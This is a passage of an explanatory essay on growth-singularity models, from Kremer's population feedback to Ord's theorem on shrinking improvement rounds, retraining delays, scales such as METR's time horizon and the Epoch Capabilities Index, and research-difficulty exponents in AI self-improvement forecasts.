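Together these assumptions make the percentage growth rate of population proportional to population, so population again follows the p = 2 hyperbola. Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates going back a million years and found that it held for most of that time.

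He also ran a test that didn't depend on the shape of one curve. When sea levels rose at the end of the last ice age, they cut off Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that started with more people should have advanced further. By 1500 they had, roughly in the order listed, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This is better evidence for the feedback than another close fit would be, though five regions are a small sample and they also differed in crops, animals and climate.

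Kremer gave no doomsday date. In a fuller version of his model, birth rates fall once incomes are high enough, so the slowdown in population growth since the 1960s doesn't contradict it. If population levels off, the same assumption about ideas implies that technology grows only exponentially.

The economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) replaces the hyperbola with a series of exponentials, each much faster than the last, fitted to two million years of estimated world output. In this fit, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. After another jump of similar size, it would double about every two weeks. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested such a jump within the following century.

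A steady growth rate after 1960 fits a series of jumps better than a hyperbola, since growth should settle down between jumps. But the world economy never reached the fitted industrial growth rate of nearly 12% a year. It grew at about 5% a year in the 1960s and closer to 3% in recent decades. The forecast of another jump also rests on only two earlier ones, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry.

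*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by David Roodman, uses a stochastic model in which the growth rate of world output tends to rise as output rises, while random shocks push the rate up or down. Each run of the model therefore gives a different future, and together the runs give a spread of singularity dates. When the model is fitted to data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the median date is 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output and took the result as a sign that the long-run pattern is unstable. When he added the depletion of natural resources, the model could also produce a collapse.

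Growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicts. In the model, this slowdown can only be a run of bad luck, because expected growth depends on the current level of output and not on whether extra output still leads to extra people. The model therefore predicts that, even after a slow half-century, growth will start accelerating again from the current level of output. If the demographic transition broke the link between extra output and extra people, that prediction is wrong and there is little support for the 2047 date.

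### Replacing people with machines

In a 2026 *Science* passage quoted by Slashdot, the economist Javier Birchenall called the doomsday equation's failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". This criticism applies to anyone who predicts a date from a fitted curve, but it has less force against the feedback itself. Growth did accelerate over thousands of years, Kremer's comparison of separated regions gives some independent evidence that population was part of the cause, and the acceleration stopped when the population response stopped.

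"1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled", an essay on the SSC Podcast (2019), argues that AI could restart the process. It credits most of its good ideas to Paul Christiano and labels itself very speculative. In the old loop, new technology raised output, output supported more people, and more people produced more technology. Extra output no longer leads to extra births. But if machines could do research, extra output could pay for more machines, and the loop would not need more births.

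This substitution could bring back the singularity in Kremer's equations. Suppose that the number of artificial researchers is proportional to the level of technology A, because better technology produces the wealth to build them. If technology's percentage growth rate is still proportional to the number of researchers, then dA/dt is proportional to A², so the exponent is 2 again.

History gives some support to the assumption that more minds produce faster progress, but it isn't enough to determine the exponent for machines. Human population and knowledge grew together over thousands of years, along with trade, cities and energy use, and von Foerster's formula fits equally well whichever of these caused the growth. Machine research would also need a steady supply of chips and money, and ideas could become harder to find faster than machines become better at finding them. A forecast that left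 out any of these factors would make the same kind of mistake as von Foerster's formula, which left out family size.

The loop would also run at a different speed. A newborn needs about twenty years to become an inventor, and Yakovenko argues that population growth stopped accelerating because its timescale had shrunk to that of a human life. A trained AI system can be copied in minutes if the hardware exists, although training a better one still takes months.

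## Why the time each round of improvement takes decides the outcome

A better model can't help build its successor until people or AI systems have designed it, trained it and put it to work. The equation dA/dt = kA^p leaves out this delay, called the generation time.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares the improvement loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A smooth curve approximates such short steps well enough. Steps in AI development can last months or years, and a smooth curve can then give a different answer from a step-by-step calculation.

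### Improvement in rounds

Let A_n be capability after n rounds, and suppose the next round adds an amount f(A_n) that depends on the current level:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If f(A) = A², the starting level is 1 and each round lasts a year, capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3.3 million, and reaches about ten trillion after six years. The solution of the continuous equation dA/dt = A² with the same start becomes infinite after one year, when capability in the model with yearly rounds has only reached 2.

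If each round takes the same amount of time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on every date. This is true even if a system squares its capability every round, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536.

Modellers can get the same result from a smooth curve by putting the delay into the equation:

dA/dt at time t = f(A(t − T))

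The current speed of improvement depends on capability a time T earlier. During the first interval of length T, that speed depends only on capability levels from before the start, which are finite, so capability rises by a finite amount. The same argument applies to every later interval. With f(A) = A², a delay of one year and a level of 1 throughout the year before the start, capability reaches 2, 4.3 and 13.3 after one, two and three years.

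### Ord's theorem

Rounds can also get shorter. Let T_n be the length of the nth round and ΔA_n the capability it adds. Ord shows that capability has a singularity exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- The round times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … grow without limit.

If the round times add up to a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish within a finite time and raise capability past any finite level. If the round times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, so capability is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability never rises above its starting level plus that total.

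Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone could complete infinitely many steps. Rounds that halve in length each time meet it, but rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't.

Larger gains can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. In Ord's example, a system multiplies its capability A by 2^A in each round but has no singularity, because its nth round takes 1/n years. A second system adds only 1/n to its capability in its nth round, yet it has a singularity because that round takes 1/n^1.01 years.

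Some arithmetic makes this contrast less impressive. Starting from 1, the first system passes 10^600 in just over two years. The second takes about 100 years to reach infinity. Six months before then, it has gained only about 530 points, and its rounds would have to last around 10^−232 years. Like Osgood's condition, the theorem classifies growth only by its behavior at infinity.

It is hard to tell from a finite record of round times whether a singularity will occur. Suppose the first round takes 100 days and each later one is 10% shorter. If that continues forever, all the rounds together take 1,000 days, so the predicted singularity falls on day 1,000. If no round can be shorter than a week, there is no singularity, but the two histories are identical until about 70 days before that date.

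### Machines that speed up their own development

The theorem shows that a singularity requires the time per round to shrink towards zero. Bigger improvements per round aren't enough. In two early models of machine intelligence, the time per round does shrink this way.

Ord presents a simplified version of the first model, by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning. In it, computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. Then AI researchers take over, and each doubling makes them think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, which adds up to 4 years.

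Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. Nothing changes until year 3.75, after four doublings. The fifth arrives at year 4, and four more follow every year, which makes nine by year 5. Growth has become a fast exponential, and how fast depends on the floor:

| Shortest possible doubling | Speed at year 4 | Speed at year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times |
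| 1 month | 64 times | 262,144 times |
| 1 week | 256 times | about 10^18 times |
| No minimum | infinite | – |

The original model, which Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, set out, starts from a slower trend and includes money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, with the human community equal to 1. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys and R the rate of spending on AI. Then

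dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = ac

The constant a is 0.1733, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term produces the singularity. At R = 1, a year's spending at the initial price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff calculated that the singularity would arrive after 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. An exact solution gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier. With a hundredth of the spending, the singularity takes less than five times as long to arrive, because the money mainly starts the loop of improvement.

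Like many physicists, Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid near that date. But he thought the community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within the 11 years of the middle case. In his equations, it reaches that size about six weeks before the singularity, when the price of computing is halving every two weeks, far less time than it takes to design and manufacture a new generation of chips. The delay in producing new chips therefore becomes a problem well before the infinity does, and even the hundredfold figure depends on ignoring it.

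The halving also requires that machines do nearly all the work. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that Moore's law was already a loop of this kind, even though chip engineers have used computers for decades. He expects that restricting Intel's engineers to computers from 1998 would slow them only a little, because computing speed isn't the main limit on their work.

Hans Moravec examined how much faster knowledge must make computers for a singularity to occur. In his model in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, and knowledge makes computers faster. If speed is proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential. If speed is proportional to the square of knowledge, there is a singularity. Moravec found the cases in between hard to analyse until his 2003 equations, in which any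 power above 1 produces a singularity.

The same threshold applies to rounds. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, and each round takes proportionally less time, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and there is no singularity. A speed-up of n log n is still too small to produce one, but n(log n)² and n^1.01 are both enough.

For infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, a machine around the hundredth generation has to be only slightly more than 1% faster than its predecessor. But the speed-up has to continue forever and apply to the whole round. If one week of every round can't be shortened, the total time is infinite however fast the machines become.

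### Generation time and doubling time

Forecasters usually report doubling times, which combine the length of a round with the size of its gain:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(A_n/A_(n−1))

A one-second round that doubles capability and a two-second round that quadruples it have the same doubling time. Doubling time is therefore convenient for comparing growth rates, but it can't show whether there will be a singularity.

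If the system that squares its capability starts from 2 and each round lasts three months, it doubles once in the first round, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. Its average doubling time therefore falls from 3 months to 1.5 months, then 0.75 months, then about 11 days. Each is half the one before, as in Solomonoff's example. But each doubling time here applies for a full three-month round, so it would be a mistake to add them up and predict infinite capability after six months. The rounds go on forever, and after two years capability is about 10^77, which is still finite.

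### How long a round takes now

Ord lists improvement loops whose rounds take very different amounts of time. An AI system can take just seconds to redesign a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

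Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days. Companies rarely publish how long they spend on post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follows. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report generation times for both stages.

The length of training runs for notable models has grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010, according to the research group Epoch AI, which means it doubles roughly every four years. The Zeno condition requires the opposite trend. However, this is weak evidence against a future reversal, because laboratories have used longer runs to train much larger models. Matching an old model's capability may take less time than it used to, even while the newest runs get longer.

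Faster progress also gives developers a reason to shorten their runs. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* explains the trade-off, although it disputes the model on empirical grounds. A laboratory with a fixed deadline can start now, or wait for better hardware and train for less time. If the computing power a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g, the total training compute is proportional to e^(gs) times the time left after the start date s. This is largest when the run lasts 1/g. With g at 0.281 a year, no run should exceed 42.6 months. If progress were ten times faster, the limit would be about four months. Epoch AI has used a version of this argument that includes software progress to estimate when training runs might stop getting longer. However, a singularity depends on how short a run can be, which this rule does not determine.

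A company can also lengthen a round on purpose. Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

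In Ord's theorem, a single six-week delay would push a singularity back by six weeks, but a 14-day wait in every round would rule it out, because infinitely many rounds would then take infinite time. This result may not carry over to real research, since the previous model could presumably keep working during the wait, and the waiting rule doesn't bind other companies.

### Does retraining stop the acceleration?

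If every new generation needed three months of training, progress could never reach a singularity. But a more efficient training method lets a laboratory train either a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in less time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson on AI systems that keep shortening their own training in this way. If the systems could do so indefinitely and fast enough, growth would be singular, though Eth and Davidson don't suggest that this is possible.

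Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much of the gain in software efficiency must go toward shortening training once AI has fully automated AI research. In its central estimate, software efficiency must double about five times for the pace of software research to double. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, training time must also halve, which takes a sixth doubling.

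A geometric series gives the effect of retraining on the schedule. If the pace of research doubles with every five doublings of efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 87% as long as the one before, and all of them together take 7.7 times as long as the first. If retraining raises the number needed from five to six, each takes 89% as long as the one before and the total is 9.2 times the first, or about 19% longer. This is close to Forethought's figure of 20%. Retraining adds a larger percentage to the total when the feedback is stronger. If a single doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace of research, retraining would make the total about 70% longer.

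Both totals are finite, so in this model retraining slows the acceleration without preventing a singularity. A minimum training time would prevent it, but perhaps only after a great deal of growth. Suppose runs start at 100 days and can't be shorter than a week. Reaching that minimum takes nearly four halvings, each accompanied by six doublings of software efficiency, so efficiency rises about eight-million-fold before the minimum takes effect. If runs can't be shorter than 50 days, it takes effect after a 64-fold gain. When that happens depends heavily on how well developers can split training across more chips, and the Forethought analysis acknowledges that retraining could slow progress much more if they can't.

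Its spreadsheet model gives longer delays, because it assumes that full automation arrives before anyone has shortened the training runs. The table shows how many months the modelled capability takes to become infinite:

| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
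| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining is continuous even in this growth model. Half of the compute always goes into training, and the AI workforce benefits from it immediately. The growth model can still reach infinity because its rounds of improvement have no minimum length. A laboratory that had to train each AI model from scratch would improve in steps, and Ord's theorem would apply.

### Loops that overlap

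Laboratories start improving the next model before the current one is finished. While a model trains, researchers can test new methods, write better tools and make existing models cheaper to run. Results arrive almost continuously, so a smooth curve may describe overall progress better than a series of steps.

Overlapping projects make progress smoother and faster, but they don't remove the delay. If twelve teams start a month apart and each take a year to build a model, using only the AI tools they had when they started, a new model appears every month. The generation time is still a year, so more frequent releases don't show that each round of improvement is getting shorter.

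The argument about delay equations also applies here. If every improvement takes at least a day to affect later research, today's progress depends only on capability reached by yesterday, so there can be no singularity, however many loops run at once. A singularity would be possible only if some loop's delay shrank to zero and its gains never ran out.

Changes to scaffolds come closest, since they can take seconds. Ord expects these improvements to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same, because scaffolds affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. The Forethought analysis treats it as more plausible that post-training and lower running costs could drive a very fast takeoff without new pretraining. They disagree about how much an AI system can improve while its base model stays fixed, which can't be determined from the theorem.

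Defenders of continuous equations can also reply that a short delay hardly matters until growth is very fast. The hyperbola from the first section, which starts at 1 and reaches infinity in year 10, has a doubling time that is always half the time remaining. A three-month delay is therefore as long as the doubling time six months before the end, when capability is 20. A one-day delay doesn't equal the doubling time until two days before the end, when capability is about 1,800. The smooth curve becomes inaccurate somewhat earlier in each case, but with a short enough delay it could still describe most of an explosion.

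### Fast growth without a singularity

According to Ord, the theorem implies that super-exponential growth without a singularity is the normal case. The theorem doesn't show that such growth would be safe. If each round doubled capability and took at least 14 days, capability could still double 26 times in a year, a gain of about 67 million times.

Progress could be dangerous even if the growth curve kept its shape. Ord gives the example of AI that simply makes research ten times faster, so a decade of human-only progress happens every year. Laws, safety research and public debate would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance, unless AI sped them up as well.

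Faster progress would also make deliberate delays less useful. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At ten times the present pace, a rival that didn't pause could make more than a year's worth of today's progress in those six weeks.

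## Which measure of intelligence is supposed to become infinite

The growth equations so far describe a quantity A that stands for capability, but researchers have no direct way to measure it. They count games won, tasks solved or calculations saved, and then convert the counts to a scale. The choice of scale can turn a straight line into an exponential, and can create or remove a singularity.

### Linear and exponential at once

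Felten's chess programs improved almost linearly for over 30 years, measured in Elo points. Leaving draws aside, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so every gain of 120 points doubles the odds of beating a fixed opponent. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating rises linearly while its odds of winning grow exponentially, doubling every 2.4 years. The Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, so linear and exponential growth can both describe the same games.

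Taking the logarithm of a measure turns exponential growth into linear growth, but it does not remove a singularity. Let B = log A, so that dB/dt = (dA/dt)/A. If A grows exponentially, with dA/dt = kA, then dB/dt = k and B rises in a straight line. If A instead follows the hyperbola A = 1/(t* − t), then B = −log(t* − t), which rises far more slowly than A but still passes every finite level before t*.

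Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. Similar measures reach a singularity on the same date, even if they grow at different rates beforehand.

Intelligence that becomes infinite on one scale stays finite on a scale with a maximum. For example, A/(1 + A) rises whenever A does. It is 0.9 when A is 9 and 0.999 when A is 999, and it reaches only 1 at t*, when A becomes infinite.

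### An infinity that breaks nothing

Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of its tasks right and improves by one percentage point a year. The table shows its mean time between failures, measured in tasks.

| Years before t* | Tasks done correctly | Average tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 1 | 99% | 100 |
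| 0.1 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 0 | 100% | infinite |

The last column is a hyperbola, 100/(t* − t), with a true singularity at t*. On that day, the system stops making mistakes on this kind of task, which may be hard to achieve but doesn't violate any law of physics.

Ord, who uses the same pair of measures, borrows a distinction from the study of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had an infinity at the event horizon as well as one at the centre. Physicists needed decades to establish that the first came only from the choice of coordinates. Ord therefore calls an infinity that disappears on another scale a coordinate singularity, and one that no change of scale can remove an essential singularity. (This is not the "essential singularity" of complex analysis.)

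The analogy is imperfect because nobody has a quantity for intelligence equivalent to the curvature of spacetime. Physicists can calculate that curvature, which doesn't depend on the coordinates, and it is finite at the horizon and infinite at the centre. A bounded scale for intelligence also proves little unless it counts something people care about, as the percentage of correct answers does, because A/(1 + A) turns any infinity into 1.

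### What the measures in use count

Researchers track AI progress mainly with the four measures below. The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI.

| Measure | What it counts | Ceiling | Meaning of an infinite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark percentage | Share of a fixed set of tasks that a model solves | 100% or slightly less | None |
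| Time horizon | Human working time of the tasks that a model completes half the time | None by definition | At least 50% success on tasks of any length |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Tendency to score well across many benchmarks | None by definition | Perfect scores on every benchmark |
| Effective compute | Calculation, adjusted for better algorithms | None by definition | Unlimited calculation, or a result older methods can't match |

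Errors in a benchmark's answer key can keep even a perfect system below 100%. Near the top and bottom of the scale, models with very different capabilities get almost the same score, so slow progress from 97% to 98% doesn't show that capability is levelling off.

**Time horizon.** Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks and fitted a curve to each AI model's chance of success:

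chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, β is the steepness of the curve, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped logistic function. When t = h, the model has a 50% chance of completing the task. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long an AI system can work alone, since AI is usually much faster than people at the tasks it completes.

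Kwa and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task a human expert can, would have an infinite horizon but need not be arbitrarily capable. By METR's definition, an infinite horizon requires only a 50% success rate, although Ord equates it with perfect reliability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is L + (1 − L)/(1 + t), which falls from 100% towards a floor L as tasks get longer. The horizon is 10 hours if L is 45%, 50 hours if L is 49%, 500 hours (about three months of full-time work) if L is 49.9%, and infinite if L is 50%. With L at 50%, the longest task that the system completes 80% of the time would take a person only 40 minutes.

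METR couldn't measure such a horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes values above 16 hours as unreliable, and *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that none of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours.

The infinity still influences forecasts through the argument that if the horizon will one day be infinite, its growth must at some point become faster than exponential. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) calls this a good argument but warns that there is little data on how sharply the trend would bend. In one forecasting model, changing the parameter for that bend can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder between 2028 and 2050. The argument also doesn't show that the curve would be smooth, because a single new model could take the horizon from a finite value to infinity.

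A change of definition can make the horizon enormous without any change in the AI. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human test-takers. On this measure, the horizon doubles every 1.9 months instead of every 6.8. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* puts Claude's horizon at about 840,000 years, but gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes if well-paid people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks. The measure depends on where two fitted curves cross. Nearly parallel curves can cross almost anywhere, or never, so a tiny change in slope could make the horizon infinite.

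Treating the ordinary horizon as proportional to capability also leads to the odd conclusion that the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives their horizons as 293 and 719 minutes. Lewis suggests that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case the logarithm of the horizon would be a better guide to capability.

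**Epoch Capabilities Index.** The method behind the index, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, places models and benchmarks on one scale:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's steepness. With α = 1, a score of 50% means that C equals D, 90% puts C 2.2 units above D, 99% puts it 4.6 units above, and 100% puts it infinitely far above. A model with perfect scores on every benchmark would therefore have infinite capability, until someone added a benchmark hard enough that the model scored below 100%. In practice, the fitting procedure penalises extreme values, so it would return a finite number.

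Even this infinity depends on the choice of curve. As Lewis points out, Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well, so the data can't determine which curve is right. With the straight line, a model reaches 100% at a finite capability.

The zero and unit of the index are also arbitrary, so a model with twice the index isn't twice as capable. The original paper put GPT-5 at 2.65, while Epoch AI now sets it at 150. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but Lewis objects that the assumed curve determines which gains count as equal.

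The same progress can be linear on the index and exponential on the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the index. If C rises steadily by 0.55 a year, the pace they measured, the horizon grows by a factor of 7.6 a year.

**Effective compute** measures improvements in algorithms by how much compute an older method would need to match a new model. It could become infinite even though unlimited calculation is physically impossible. If the older method levels off below the new model's performance, no amount of compute would close the gap. Ord also doubts that unlimited effective compute would make AI better than people at everything. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check, and performance may stall where no such check exists.

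A measure can also go to infinity without speeding up the improvement loop. A singularity requires each round of improvement to take less time than the last, and Ord notes that the time horizon measures the length of tasks, not the speed of work.

### Does a growth test survive a change of scale?

Jafari and colleagues propose a safety test that depends on an estimate of the feedback exponent p. They claim that the exponent and their tests are unaffected by any strictly monotone rescaling of the individual losses, meaning any change to the error scores that preserves their order. If so, the choice of scale would hardly matter.

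The claim fails even for affine changes, which multiply a scale by a positive constant and add another constant, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. These changes can't create or remove a singularity, but they can change the exponent. Suppose capability I grows exponentially, with dI/dt = I, so p = 1. On the shifted scale J = I + b, growth follows dJ/dt = J − b, and the exponent an operator would measure is

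J/(J − b)

When I is 2, adding 1 to every value on the scale gives an exponent of 1.5, and subtracting 1 gives 0.5. The difference shrinks as I grows, but nobody knows whether today's AI is far enough up the scale for the difference to be small. Jafari and colleagues set capability to zero at a reference date, so their result depends on the date they chose.

Other monotone changes of scale can change the exponent. If dI/dt = kI^p and J = I^q, with q positive, the exponent for J is 1 + (p − 1)/q. This is on the same side of 1 as p, but q = 10 turns 1.5 into 1.05, which might be indistinguishable from 1 in noisy data. An exponential rescaling can move the exponent from below 1 to above it. If p = 0.5 and J = e^I, then dJ/dt = kJ√(log J), and the measured exponent for J is above 1 although neither I nor J becomes infinite in finite time.

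A monotone change of scale can also create a singularity. The paper's capability scale has a maximum. The repair suggested earlier, which uses the logarithm of the error above its minimum, is a monotone rescaling of the loss, but it removes that maximum and allows the scale to become infinite.

The paper's definition of a singularity also includes cases in which capability stays finite but its rate of increase becomes infinite. Rescaling can remove these singularities too. If capability is 1 − √(t* − t), its rate of increase becomes infinite at t*, but the square of its distance from 1 is t* − t, which falls to zero at a steady rate.

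The date on which a system first does something specific, such as proving a particular theorem, stays the same however we rescale intelligence. A forecast about a specific task can therefore be right or wrong whatever scale we use, but "AI will be a thousand times more capable by 2030" is meaningless until the forecaster names a measure.

### Can one number stand for intelligence?

A more basic objection is that intelligence isn't a single quantity. Researchers weight skills differently, so they may not agree on which of two systems is more intelligent. Ord adds that even an agreed ranking wouldn't determine what numbers to assign. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Ord cites, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, rather than as skill itself.

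There is some evidence for a common factor. AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people's scores on different mental tests are correlated. The one-number model of Ho and colleagues predicts scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results, where 1 is a perfect fit. But Ho and colleagues concede that one number can't cleanly capture capability. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks.

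The common factor is weaker still when the comparison includes people. Some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI, so *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single axis with four. Lewis compares general capability to skill at football. Fans can agree that Zidane was better than an average professional, but they can't say what "twice as good as Zidane" would mean. Early thermometers also disagreed with one another, but physicists eventually found a scale that didn't depend on the liquid inside. Lewis hopes for a similar scale for AI but doesn't expect one soon.

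This objection is serious for anyone who uses "intelligence" as A in dA/dt = kA^p, because the value of p depends on a scale that nobody has justified. But it doesn't rule out rapid improvement in AI. We can tell from a ranking that each system is better than the last, and if we also have dates, we can tell that improvements are arriving faster.

Modellers can also avoid the problem by measuring efficiency. Ord describes a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which AI can already do research as well as a person, and A is the AI's computational efficiency. To measure A, researchers only have to judge that two systems perform equally well. If the newer one needs half as much computation, efficiency has doubled, and the same chips provide twice as much AI labour.

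The drawback is that the model no longer describes an intelligence explosion. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, and considers it something of a lower bound because AI could also become more intelligent. But it is a lower bound only if extra copies are useful. A thousand researchers of ordinary ability may never find what one exceptional researcher would, and Lewis asks how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915. At t* the model has an unlimited supply of researchers of fixed ability, and how much they could discover depends on how quickly research gets harder.

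## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it

Doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*). If AI research gets harder in the same way, a growing workforce of artificial researchers might be only just enough to keep progress going. Economists have an equation for how the size of the workforce and the difficulty of the research together affect progress.

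### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 for technology in general, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes how modellers now use it for AI:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the computational efficiency of AI software, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.4, doubling them raises the rate by only 32%, because some researchers do the same work or get in each other's way.

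The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ A^(−β). If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 29%. If β is 0, the growth rate stays constant, and if β is negative, each discovery makes the next one easier.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore accelerates only if β is negative. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but notes that past estimates of β for software aren't negative. Software has improved quickly because the research effort has grown, not because the problems have become easier.

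AI that can do the research changes the equation, because the number of researchers then depends on the software. If C is the available compute, AI labour is L = C × A, and substituting this gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, C^λ is a constant, and this is the power-law equation with a feedback exponent p of 1 + λ − β. It has a singularity when p is above 1, which means when λ is greater than β. Modellers usually state the condition with the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, which has to be above 1. (Ord's own r is the exponent p.)

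Each doubling in efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ, but it also makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard. If λ is greater than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

### The same r can give very different dates

Although r determines whether the model has a singularity, the date depends on the difference between λ and β. The table assumes that efficiency initially grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year and that the stock of chips is constant.

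| λ | β | r | p | Thousandfold gain (years) | Singularity (year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 13.4 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.9 | none |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 1.08 | 7.6 | 17.9 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 7.1 |

The first row uses the estimates for a chess program given below. The third row uses the default values in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. The last row has the same r as the third but no duplicated effort, and its singularity comes more than ten years earlier.

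Historical data often reveal r without revealing λ and β separately. If the number of researchers and the efficiency of software both grow at steady rates, L^λ A^(−β) has to stay constant, so λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. Dividing gives

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Any pair of exponents with the right ratio fits such data equally well, so a forecaster could know r exactly and still not know whether the singularity is seven or eighteen years away.

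### Estimates for chips and for the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 and used a version of this ratio to measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. For the American economy, the quantity that improves is total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital don't explain. They measured research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers.

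The published estimate of β for the whole economy is 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. An earlier version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* has a β of 3.4, and its other estimates vary widely:

- For corn, soybeans and wheat, β ranges from 3.7 to 7.2, depending on the crop and on which research counts.
- For cotton, it is 2.5 on one measure of research and −0.9 on another.
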